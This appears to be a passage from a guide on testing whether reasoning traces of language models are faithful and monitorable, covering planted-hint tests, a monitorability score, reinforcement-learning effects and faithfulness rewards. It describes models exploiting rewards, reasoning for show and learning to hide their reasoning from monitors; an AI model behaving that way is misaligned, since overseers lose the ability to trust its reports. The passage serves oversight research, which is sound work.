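| Does the trace disclose what influenced it? | Plant a hint, then move it to a different wrong option | The answer follows the hint and the trace doesn't mention it |
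| Are the facts in the trace right? | Check moves, sums or tool outputs with a script | Errors persist in traces with correct answers |
| Can the intended reader follow it? | Check the language with a script and have someone read 50 traces | Mixed languages, missing steps or empty phrases |

About 400 traces per checkpoint, the number in the chess study, are enough to estimate a percentage to within five points. The hint test also needs questions on which the hint has no effect, to catch traces that falsely report using it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) multiplies the share of real influences that a monitor detects from the trace by the share of unaffected responses that it correctly identifies as unaffected, so a model that always reports using the hint scores zero.

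They used this score to follow two warm-started models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. When the models trained on mathematics problems alone, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and never got back to that peak. When they trained on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The score did not reliably rise when accuracy did. A good result early in training can therefore no longer hold by the end, and the score depends on the problems used for reinforcement learning as well as on the warm start.

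If the traces get worse, the developer can add a measure of faithfulness to the reward. Yu and colleagues rewarded causal importance and sufficiency, which improved both without lowering accuracy. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made vision-language models less faithful, and tried giving credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. *Drop the Act* (2026) filters out rollouts in which the model keeps reasoning for show after settling on an answer, using a detector that reads a frozen copy of the model.

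Rewards of this kind could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Turpin and colleagues caution against penalising a model when a monitor catches it exploiting a reward, because earlier work found that enough of this pressure has that effect. At least one test should therefore stay out of the reward, so that it can still detect a model that has learned to satisfy the others.

These tests have little track record outside puzzles, board games and multiple-choice questions. When an agent works for hours on a codebase, many things can influence it, and there is no planted hint to look for. A developer can at least remove or change one input at a time, such as a code comment or a search result, and check whether the trace mentions the inputs that change what the agent does.
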